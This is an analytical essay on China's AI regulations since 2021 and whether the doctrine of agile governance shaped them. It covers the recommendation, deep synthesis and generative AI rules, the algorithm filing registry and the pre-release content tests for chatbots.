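# Agile governance and China's AI regulations since 2021

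## What agile governance means and what China's AI rules require

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules, each aimed at one kind of technology. Since 2021 its regulators have issued binding rules on the algorithms that choose what people see online, on synthetic images, sound and text, and on generative AI services such as chatbots. China has no overarching AI law like the European Union's AI Act. Chinese officials call their method "small, fast, flexible" (*xiao, kuai, ling*), meaning they issue narrow rules quickly and revise them later. Many scholars call it agile governance, a doctrine in which a government regulates early with incomplete, revisable rules, cooperates with the firms it regulates and tries mild measures before strict ones.

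The doctrine's best-known Chinese advocate is Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who heads its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. Other Chinese scholars defend the approach in similar terms. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the law professor Zhang (2026) praises a pattern of "rapid, targeted regulatory responses to concrete problems" and offers it to other countries as an alternative to a single comprehensive framework.

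The doctrine of agile governance may have shaped China's rules, or the label may merely fit them. A good match between the two cannot show which is true. Regulators who believed in agile governance would have written narrow, quick, revisable rules, but so might regulators who had never heard of it and were dealing with one political worry at a time using the powers they had. The better evidence is who held the doctrine, when they held it, and whether the people drafting the rules acted on it.

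### The pacing problem and Xue's three elements

Agile governance is an answer to what scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 episode of the Sinica podcast, Kuo gives the example of cars, which reached the roads before there were speed limits or driving licences. Xue, the episode's guest, thinks AI is an unusually bad case. New frontier models now come out within months or even weeks of each other, and AI affects nearly every part of economic life, unlike biotechnology, which affects only certain sectors.

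Xue then described how governments normally regulate. Officials review all the evidence, try to close every gap, consult experts and stakeholders on the text, and take it through due process. Being this thorough takes so long that the rule is out of date by the time it is finished, because what it regulates has already changed.

His alternative has three elements. Rule-makers move fast and accept that they cannot be comprehensive or accurate about everything. Regulators and companies stop treating each other as enemies. And the government starts with light-touch tools. Xue had made the same points to Senator Bernie Sanders at a meeting on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026, according to the transcript in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Quick rules may have "some holes here and there",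 he said, but the government can update them later. He also said officials should avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work", except where there is clear danger to public interests.

Accepting incomplete rules makes sense only if regulators later revise them, so the record of revision matters more to the doctrine than the speed of the first draft. Partnership depends on trust. In *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, Zhu (2026) argues that trust among officials, firms and the other parties will decide whether the approach stays immature or becomes a model that others could follow.

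Agile governance differs from deregulation because it still imposes duties. It imposes them sooner and in rougher form, then corrects them. When Kuo raised the comparison, Xue answered that the aim is to keep the function of governance while dropping the slow, official way of achieving it. The preference for light tools applies only to how severely the state punishes firms that break rules. Even there, Xue's exception for public danger is wide, particularly in China, where the state has great freedom to decide what endangers the public.

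The exception also makes the doctrine hard to refute, because a supporter can count a lenient rule as the nudge and a strict rule as the response to danger. Speed and later revision are therefore better tests than severity.

### How the term entered Chinese policy

The term "agile governance" came from outside China. In January 2018 the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, launched a global initiative on agile governance. It wanted policymakers to balance safety and precaution against room for companies to test new products. Its white paper, *Agile Governance* (2018), defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and adds that governments no longer develop policy alone. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* treats the white paper as the term's first appearance.

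Agile governance reached Chinese AI policy about a year and a half later, on 17 June 2019, when the national expert committee published eight principles for "responsible AI". The first seven include fairness, privacy, controllability and shared responsibility, and the eighth is "agile governance". Xue, the doctrine's main advocate, was the committee's director, and Technology Times reported him explaining the principles to the public. The first binding rule followed two and a half years later.

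That is evidence of influence, but it is weaker than it appears. The translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) gives the whole eighth principle in a few sentences. The principle calls on developers and others to respect the natural laws of AI development, to find and resolve risks while promoting innovation, to keep improving management and governance systems, and to study the risks of more advanced AI. It doesn't mention issuing incomplete rules on purpose or nudging before punishing. Xue's 2026 statements are much more explicit, but they came after the rules they describe.

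The committee was also not closely connected to the people who wrote those rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, links it to the Ministry of Science and Technology. A different agency led the drafting, and the ministry signed neither of the first two rules. The ministry did co-sign general guidance on algorithms in September 2021, so it had some part in the process. The other official uses of "agile governance" that Hua cites are in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and a technical committee's safety framework of September 2024, both issued after all three rules had taken effect.

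### Who makes the rules, and how they rank

The National People's Congress, China's national legislature, and its standing committee pass laws. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank lower still. *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022), from the legal portal China Justice Observer, lists the synthetic media provisions as a departmental rule. The rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI have the same rank.

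A departmental rule binds companies nationwide, but laws and administrative regulations override it where they conflict. The three AI rules therefore rely on existing statutes, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Ministries can issue rules quickly because the legislature does not have to vote on them, but Chinese law limits the penalties that ministries can create on their own authority. A comprehensive AI law would rank above all three rules.

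The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet content regulator, led the work on each of the rules. Among its co-signers, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry, the State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection, and the Ministry of Public Security deals with fraud and other crime, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The table lists the formal details from the rules, with draft dates from Sheehan.

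| | Recommendation rules | Deep synthesis rules | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for comment | 27 August 2021 | 28 January 2022 | 11 April 2023 |
| Final text adopted | 31 December 2021 | 25 November 2022 | 10 July 2023 |
| In force | 1 March 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Issuing bodies | CAC; industry ministry; police ministry; market regulator | CAC; industry ministry; police ministry | CAC; planning commission; ministries of education, science, industry and police; broadcasting regulator |
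| Scope | Algorithms that select, rank or generate information for users, or dispatch work | Tools that generate or alter text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes | Generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Penalties in the rule itself | Warning first; then suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | No fine of its own; penalties under other laws | No fine of its own; warning or order to correct, then suspension of the service |

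The CAC and its partners took about four months to finalize their draft rules on recommendation algorithms, ten months for synthetic media and three for generative AI. These intervals are short for binding national rules, although ten months is long by the standard Xue set for AI.

### The recommendation rules

This first rule is only relatively narrow. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) covers five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank it, filter searches, or dispatch and make decisions. The rule therefore applies to news feeds and to the software that assigns orders to delivery riders.

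The political core is control of content. Providers must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and display suitable material on front pages and in lists of trending searches. Around that core the drafters placed a set of protections for ordinary people:

- Users can refuse recommendations that target their personal characteristics, or switch algorithmic recommendation off, and the provider must then stop at once. They can also delete the tags that a service has attached to them.
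- Sellers may not use a customer's habits or tendencies to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms.
- Platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest, and must develop proper algorithms for allocating orders and setting pay, hours and rewards.
- Providers may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

Services able to influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC, in what is now known as the algorithm registry.

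Some of this breadth came from the agencies that joined late. According to DigiChina's comparison of the draft and final texts, the draft left administration to the CAC alone. The final version added three agencies. It also added an article against using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, probably because the market regulator had joined. A ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" was dropped. Bargaining between agencies explains such changes at least as well as a theory of governance does.

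The penalties look like Xue's light tools. For a breach of the opt-out duty, officials first issue a warning or public criticism and set a deadline for correction. They fine the company only if it refuses or the case is serious, and the maximum of 100,000 yuan, around 15,000 US dollars, is trivial for a large platform. But the maximum may be low as much because of limits on the fines departmental rules can set as because of any wish to be gentle. The articles on prices and workers carry no penalty of their own and refer officials to other applicable laws and rules.

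The filing duty is harder to reconcile with agile governance. Under the written rules, a provider files within ten working days of starting its service, and officials accept the filing if the materials are complete. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes a much stricter practice, in which filing is a mandatory condition of market access and regulators can keep a product from launching. The paper still calls China's approach "agile and adaptive", which suggests that the phrase refers more to the step-by-step growth of the rules than to light regulation.

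### The deep synthesis rules

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved rules on it at an office meeting on 3 November 2022, and the formal order adopting them is dated 25 November. The CAC posted the rules on its website on 11 December, according to the page stamp on its *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The rules were adopted five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, though the December date could make them look like a response to it.

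The deep synthesis rules nonetheless covered chatbots. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, define deep synthesis to include question-and-answer dialogue, voice cloning, face swapping, image generation and virtual scenes. They impose duties on the companies that offer such services and on those that supply the underlying technology. App stores must check that a service has completed its security assessment and filing.

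The best-known requirement is labelling. Providers must add a technical mark that does not interfere with use to everything their users generate or edit. If the result could confuse or mislead the public, as with a cloned voice or a swapped face, they must also add a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove or hide the mark or the label.

Providers must verify each user's real identity, for instance by mobile or identity card number, before letting them publish anything. A company that offers face or voice editing must prompt its users to notify anyone whose face or voice they edit and to get that person's separate consent. The company does not have to check that they did so, which makes the consent duty weaker than summaries tend to suggest. Tools that generate or edit faces or voices also need a security assessment, which the company can carry out itself or give to a professional body.

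Providers must review both user inputs and the system's outputs, keep logs, and report illegal material to the authorities. Such requirements are hard to describe as a nudge. One article does encourage industry associations to set standards and practise self-discipline, which is about the closest the text comes to partnership with firms.

### The Interim Measures

The 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to Xue's language. Their title calls them "interim", which Zhang takes as a sign that regulators expected to revise the text and left room for a fuller law. In AGORA's version of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 3 gives equal weight to development and security and calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision graded by type of service. A later article directs ministries to find regulatory methods compatible with innovation.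 The science ministry signed these rules but not the two earlier ones, and the final text was milder than the CAC's April draft. However, the word "agile" does not appear in any of the three rules.

The clearest concession to industry is the measures' limited scope. They apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, including those offered through programming interfaces. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop generative AI or use it internally do not fall under this rule if they don't offer it to the public.

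At that point, providers must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take effective measures to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the training data. If people label that data by hand, providers must write clear labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work.

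Generated content must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion or separatism, among many other prohibitions. Providers must also act against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose data. The measures hold them responsible as producers of online content, which is demanding because nobody can fully predict what these systems will generate. A provider that finds illegal output must stop and remove it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities.

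The measures refer to the deep synthesis rules for labelling. They require services able to influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing that the recommendation rules created. A public generative AI service must also complete a separate generative AI filing. Officials punish breaches under existing statutes where those contain a suitable penalty. Otherwise, they can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem, and they suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

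## Three explanations of why the rules came one at a time

Regulators wrote separate rules for news feeds, deepfakes and chatbots instead of covering them all in one set of rules or waiting and writing a law. There are three main explanations. The law professor Zhang Linghan describes a deliberate method, in which officials deal with each problem as it appears. Matt Sheehan's research points instead to the party's wish to control information, to public scandals and to the working habits of the CAC. Another law professor, Angela Zhang, thinks the government kept regulation light to help the industry grow. More than one of these explanations can be true, and they differ in how large a role Xue Lan's doctrine of agile governance could have played.

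### A deliberate method

According to Zhang Linghan, regulators respond to risks that people can already observe, govern how a service uses a technology more than the technology itself, and build each rule on the previous one. The rules therefore appeared in the same order as the problems. The first covered recommendation algorithms, because platforms were already using them to decide what people read. The next covered realistic fakes. Generative AI then needed its own rule because a chatbot can cause trouble in almost any field. Anyone drafting a single law in 2021 would have had to guess what problems generative AI would cause.

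Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an outside researcher, Sheehan (2024). He writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that Chinese regulators often rush out a rule and issue another when the first proves inadequate. He says this can look haphazard but is often intentional, because officials can see which measures work and then do more of them.

He also describes what amounts to a rehearsal for the detailed rules. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with the big platforms and drafted a self-discipline pledge for firms that use recommendation algorithms. By 2020 the alliance was offering a certificate for trustworthy news recommendation systems. In November and December 2019, the CAC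 also issued two regulations with cruder versions of later duties, including labels on deepfakes and manual control of trending topics. The detailed rules followed two to three years later.

The sequence of pledges, then a rough rule, then a better one is close to what Xue recommends. But the CAC could have learned to work this way without Xue's help. Chinese officials already called this way of working with companies "collaborative governance" and had used it for years to regulate the sharing economy. The CAC's website also reposted an analysis praising one of the 2019 regulations for following the principle that "urgent needs come first".

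The evidence is weaker for the claim that China responds rapidly. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, attacked recommendation algorithms in September 2017, and the CAC published its draft rules almost four years later. The deep synthesis rules came nearly four years after China's first viral face-swap video, though the pandemic accounts for some of the delay. The quick responses were stopgaps, such as the ban on using technology to fabricate a person's likeness, which a legislative subcommittee announced two months after that video. The Interim Measures were the only final rules issued less than eight months after a new problem appeared.

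Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to follow the European Union's debate over its AI Act and learn from it. The EU moved slowly, so they had to go ahead without a foreign model, which they described as an added difficulty. A convinced supporter of early, imperfect regulation would probably not see it that way, but the analysts were advisers and may not speak for the regulators.

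The habit of issuing narrow rules is also older than the doctrine. For much of the 2000s and early 2010s, Chinese ministries governed the internet through separate, narrow regulations, which the legislature later drew on in the Cybersecurity Law of 2017. The World Economic Forum launched its agile governance initiative only in 2018. Zhang Linghan may therefore be right that officials work this way on purpose, but agile governance may not be the reason.

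### Party control, public scandal and bureaucracy

Sheehan works backward. He takes the finished text of a rule, breaks it into its terms and requirements, and looks for where each one came from. He pictures the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- **Real-world roots:** a new technology, business model or social change creates a problem and limits the possible responses.
- **Xi Jinping and party ideology:** the leadership's outlook determines what counts as a problem and which solutions are acceptable.
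- **The "world of ideas":** scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over what to do.
- **The party and state bureaucracies:** agencies draft the rule, bargain over it and issue it.

Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail, though he has done so with some other policies. Most of the work happened in the last two layers.

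The recommendation rules began with Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. It was owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the company did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The *People's Daily* replied within weeks that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary, and in September 2017 its website ran a critical article on each of three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks, the broadcasting regulator permanently closed another ByteDance app, and Zhang apologised.

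Sheehan thinks the decisive issue was who chose the news, though the complaints about vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements were real. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, and Toutiao had handed that choice to software. This explains why the rules require platforms to intervene by hand in their lists of top searches.

The protection for delivery workers has a different source. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the food delivery market, set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and drove against traffic. Its reporters drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. The article went viral, state media took up the issue, and in July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set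 delivery times. The CAC's draft followed in August and included a provision on workers. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason for that provision. This is the best-documented link between an outside idea and a provision in any of the rules.

Officials addressed the cause of public anger but suppressed the people who tried to organise around it. Police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

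Deepfakes came to the regulators' attention through entertainment. In February 2019 an internet user calling himself "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days, and the first of the CAC's two 2019 regulations followed that November. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee listed both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the internet issues that needed regulation.

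In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, published a report calling the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the new term, but within two years it was in the title of the CAC's draft. Sheehan could not establish how it got there, and he suspects that Tencent's success may have partly backfired. Its report described many useful kinds of AI-generated media, and the regulators adopted a similarly broad definition. Because that definition included text, a rule that began with face-swapping also covered chatbots.

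In its report, Tencent also asked governments for a "tolerant and prudent" approach, which is almost the phrase that the Interim Measures later used. The wording that sounds most like Xue's doctrine was therefore already in use before the Measures, including by a company with a commercial interest in it.

The algorithm registry may have had several sources. China has long required people to register everything from books to building projects, and the CAC had created a registry for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, one expert pointed the CAC to New York City's public list of the algorithms its agencies use.

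All this explains what is in the rules better than it explains why there are several of them. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes went through the same technical committee and appeared in the same Central Committee document, and the same CAC bureau appears to have drafted both rules. The CAC could have combined them, but it published two drafts five months apart, which nothing in the scandals required. Habit or a deliberate method could explain the separate drafts.

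Sheehan's approach of tracing a text backward can reveal the source of a clause about delivery riders. It is less likely to reveal who persuaded officials to write short rules instead of a long law, because no clause records that decision.

### Leniency to help industry

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang starts from the idea that a law can influence people through what it signals, apart from any punishment. She applies this idea mainly to the Interim Measures and to local AI legislation. She argues that the Interim Measures mostly repeat existing law and leave hard questions unanswered. For example, they prohibit providers from infringing intellectual property when training a model but don't define what counts as infringement. She concludes that the measures give the public little protection and that their main function was to reassure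 investors.

Investors needed reassurance by 2023, because the economy was weak and the government's campaign against technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had cut their market value by more than a trillion US dollars. The state is also deeply involved in AI as an investor, data supplier and customer, so it has little reason to be strict. Several agencies had negotiated the final text, so businesses could see from its softer wording that the supporters of growth had won the argument.

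Angela Zhang describes a split policy, strict on information and friendly to industry. She worries that the state will act too late. She expects Beijing to respond firmly to an obvious danger, because failure would damage the party's standing, but many of AI's risks are uncertain, and by the time the harm is plain it may be impossible to reverse. This argument directly challenges the method Zhang Linghan praises, waiting for observable problems, which works when the early problems are small enough to learn from.

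The companies' experience only partly fits the leniency argument. Sheehan reports that some had to make more than five separate filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. An engineering manager at a delivery platform told him that changing the dispatch algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan also thinks the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies, though none from the state. Angela Zhang herself says China was the first country to require, in effect, a licence before certain generative AI services could launch. As she would expect, the burden was heaviest on services able to influence public opinion, but those include the best-known chatbots.

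The timing of the rules is a bigger difficulty. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically and economically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. They place the recommendation and deep synthesis rules in a "crackdown era", when the economy had rebounded and officials believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. ChatGPT then showed that China was still behind, growth slumped, and companies and scholars pushed back against the CAC's draft on generative AI. The state planning commission, which is responsible for economic growth, was listed second among the final version's signatories, directly after the CAC.

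A wish to help industry therefore cannot explain why China began regulating AI one rule at a time, but it helps explain why China continued to do so. Singer and Sheehan say the same turn towards growth led China to delay its plans for a comprehensive AI law. Their pattern is based on only a few periods, however, and they acknowledge that it gives no clear prediction for 2025, when China's AI companies were strong and its economy was weak.

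### What companies and the public contributed

Agile governance calls for partnership, so it matters whether anyone outside the state had real influence. Chen and Xu argue in *State, Society, and Market* that officials, companies and the public produce China's AI norms together. Their clearest case is the protection of children. The Interim Measures require providers to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to generative AI, a duty that the April 2023 draft had applied to users of all ages. Chen and Xu trace the idea to limits on online gaming that date from 2005 and attribute its spread largely to parents' demands for stricter controls. Tencent and the video company Kuaishou helped write one of the technical standards for children's services.

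Some of this cooperation is hard to tell apart from obedience. Chen and Xu count ByteDance's 2021 decision to limit verified users under 14 to 40 minutes a day as self-regulation. But ByteDance did this during the crackdown, three years after the state closed one of its apps. Child protection is also an easy case, because parents, companies and the party broadly agree about it. Chen and Xu say that politically sensitive areas need separate study.

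Zhu finds more conflict among the six groups he identifies in Chinese AI policy. He finds that their interests converge on building up the country's AI capabilities, compete over the agenda for responsible AI, and collide over how to govern generative AI. The Interim Measures came out of the dispute over generative AI, which was the sharpest. Their flexible wording may reflect a compromise between agencies and companies, regardless of what any of them thought about governance theory.

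### Whether Xue's doctrine influenced the drafters

One reason to think agile governance influenced the rules is that the national expert committee named it in its 2019 principles, two years before the first draft rule. Sheehan also lists Xue, his Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng and their institute, I-AIIG, among notable contributors to China's debate. He writes that the institute produced "sophisticated reports" that drew lessons from how other countries regulated algorithms and made recommendations for China.

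Those reports are the most promising evidence, but Sheehan does not say what they recommended or when they appeared. His paper came out on 10 July 2023, the day regulators adopted the Interim Measures, so the reports must be older than that. It is unclear whether they also predate August 2021, when the CAC published its first draft.

Other work from Xue's circle is either too general or too late. *Experts advocate international AI cooperation, governance* (Song and Luan, 2021) reports that the computer scientist Andrew Yao, I-AIIG's chair, called for a "balanced and inclusive" system of AI governance at a forum in December 2021. The recommendation rules were then weeks from completion, and the phrase could describe almost any policy. *算法全球治理* ("Global Governance of Algorithms"; Jia, Zhao and Zhou, 2022) deals with international questions, including whether algorithms trained on road-test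 data in different countries should be able to cross borders. Jia and Zhao did write an article with Xue on agile governance in practice, but not until 2024.

In the same year, I-AIIG and the technology company Alibaba issued a joint consultation paper, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach"). It urges patience with the technology, warns against regulating too early, and recommends an "agile and flexible" framework for newer kinds of AI. All three rules were already in force when it was issued. Two of its four authors worked for Alibaba, which must comply with those rules, and the paper includes a feature promoting Alibaba's models. It concludes that failing to develop is the greatest danger. Angela Zhang quotes nearly the same line from a Chinese legal scholar's July 2023 article, and Singer and Sheehan say it is a common phrase in party circles, so its use in the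 paper is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

By late 2025 the institute's emphasis had shifted. I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025) criticises the attitude of "development first, governance later". It recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and standards that bring in safety while a technology is still being developed. These measures are more forward-looking than waiting for visible problems, so if Xue's institute had designed that earlier approach, it had since moved beyond it.

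The main argument against influence is that the expert committee's ties were to the science ministry, which led AI policy until about 2020, then lost ground to the CAC and signed neither of the first two rules. Sheehan's detailed history of those two rules does not mention Xue, I-AIIG or agile governance, although it does mention sociologists, a magazine, Tencent and New York City.

Despite the absence of a signature, Xue's ideas could have reached the drafters through consultations that left no trace in the public record. The CAC has limited AI expertise of its own and may consult more than a hundred people on one regulation. Some of them draft passages, and Sheehan notes that they often include scholars from think tanks linked to other ministries. The CAC does not always publish their names.

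Better evidence would include a paper by Xue or I-AIIG from before August 2021 that recommended several narrow, revisable rules instead of one law, which would show that the advice was available in time. A list of advisers or a drafter's account would show whether the CAC received it. Stronger evidence would be a decision that the doctrine recommends but political convenience would not explain, such as setting a fixed date to review a rule or removing a content control because it had not worked. If officials began to call the rules agile only after issuing them, and cited public opinion and the Central Committee's instructions in their internal papers, the term would only be a later description of the rules.

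The public evidence currently favours the view that agile governance was a label for the recommendation and deep synthesis rules rather than an influence on them. Sheehan has traced their main provisions to other sources, and the CAC had been issuing narrow rules long before anyone in China called the practice agile. Influence is more plausible for the Interim Measures. The science ministry signed them, I-AIIG's reports already existed, and scholars helped to soften the text. But the economic slump and the companies' lobbying also favoured a milder rule, and either could have produced one without Xue.

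## How the rules and the filing registry changed with experience

The CAC published a strict draft of its generative AI rules in April 2023 and a milder final version in July. The draft corrected the earlier deep synthesis rules, which came shortly before ChatGPT and covered chatbots but contained little about how a company should build one. Kawashima's (2025) Japanese study of how China balances regulation and innovation, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, concludes that ChatGPT exposed gaps which the CAC then set out to fill. Kawashima doubts that officials rushed the draft out after GPT-4 appeared in March, because the draft's articles on pre-training and hand-labelled data suggest long preparation.

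The CAC kept the deep synthesis rules in force and added another rule, so it made its main revisions between the draft and the final text.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The table compares the final measures with Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) English translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*.

| | April draft | July final text |
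|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of outputs | Content "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only; research and internal use exempt |
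| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every provider, before serving the public | Services able to influence public opinion |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warning or correction order; then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning or correction order; then suspension |

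The accuracy clauses changed most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations, and no developer can fully prevent them. Kawashima notes that the draft, read strictly, would have allowed no hallucinations. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe the new wording on training data as replacing a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. Companies train models on so much internet text that they could never have guaranteed all of it was true.

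The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. In English, the draft seems to regulate research and development in their own right. But the Chinese sentence can also mean research, development or use *for the purpose of* serving the public, which is how Kawashima translates it. On that reading, the July text clarified the scope, and regulators gave up little power.

The CAC also lost little by dropping the fine. The maximum was small, and under both versions officials first apply existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law.

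Some clauses became stricter. The final text requires companies to use base models from lawful sources and lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. It also dropped the draft's ban on providers profiling users based on what they typed, as Sun and Zeng point out. Kawashima thinks the final text eased the duty to disclose information about data and algorithms to inspectors. Sun and Zeng think the duty became narrower but more demanding, because inspectors can ask for the training data itself and not just a description.

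The CAC relaxed the wording of the filing requirement but gave up little of its power. The final text no longer requires every provider to submit a security assessment before launch, which Sun and Zeng read as a more targeted approach. But Pi and colleagues found that in practice the filing duty applies to every AI service open to the public, and officials test generative models before release.

### Why the CAC softened the draft

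The draft never took effect, so nobody had any experience of enforcing it. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) calls the three months between the two versions "unusually quick". The rewriting was even quicker, as the CAC approved the new text on 23 May, 13 days after public consultation closed and seven weeks before publishing it.

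Kawashima attributes the change to pressure from companies and other parts of the government. About two weeks after the draft appeared, a Baidu vice-president told a conference at Renmin University that the accuracy duty conflicted with how generative AI works, and that officials should first concentrate on illegal uses. An engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry made a similar complaint. On 28 April the Politburo, a body of the party's senior leaders, called for paying attention to general-purpose AI, creating an environment that favours innovation, and preventing risk. Kawashima thinks the leaders probably had the draft in mind. Six other agencies then joined the CAC in signing the final version.

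The CAC removed duties that nobody could meet, apparently because it listened to people who understood the technology. No record of the negotiations is public, so this explanation rests on the timing and the revised wording, but it fits the evidence well. Sun and Zeng also think feedback from Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and other companies shaped the text.

### How a company files

The filing system, which officials have run since 2022, is an easier place to look for signs that they learned from applying a rule. It now has two main parts.

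The older part is the algorithm registry. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people, terms that the rules do not define. It submits three kinds of information through a CAC website:

- **The company:** its business licence, the identity of its legal representative, and the name and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm.
- **The algorithm:** its type, technical details and a security self-assessment.
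- **The product:** what it does, how users reach the algorithm, how many use it each month, and what protections it has for young people.

The company writes the self-assessment on a CAC template. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) examined the registry's user manual but could not tell what "security" meant in the self-assessment, because companies upload it privately. Pi and colleagues have since described separate templates for seven types of algorithm. The templates for recommendation systems focus on bias, manipulation and users' freedom to choose, while those for generative AI focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output. The researchers doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions.

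For each filing, the CAC publishes only the names of the company, algorithm and product, the type of algorithm, its main purpose and a filing number. It releases these details in batches of Word documents and has no searchable database. Companies must report changes within ten working days and cancel a filing within twenty working days of closing a service.

The generative AI filing is the newer part of the registry. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it in 2024. The company applies to the provincial branch of the CAC and submits its self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials accounts to test the model before release. If the officials dislike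 the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds. The central CAC completes the filing and announces it. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or mainly pass documents to Beijing, and practice may vary by province.

Providers of generative AI services file twice because officials added a second procedure without removing the first. The Interim Measures mention only the algorithm filing, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the second procedure, a mix of online forms, meetings and tests. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law might follow. The filings differ in purpose, since the first concerns a service's effects on its users and the second concerns the underlying model, including its training data.

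This also helps explain why scholars disagreed over whether China had a registry or a licensing system. According to Bit Wise, the algorithm filing is largely a formality, while officials can use the generative AI filing to keep a product off the market.

### The tests before release

In the main test, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), a company asks its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, says companies need at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, plus a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords that they update weekly.

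The vendor also lists two more sets of at least 500 prompts each. A model should refuse every prompt in one set and answer every prompt in the other, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. Kawashima cites a *Financial Times* report that the checks cover questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and whether Xi Jinping resembles Winnie the Pooh. The CAC does not publish its own tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected political content to come first.

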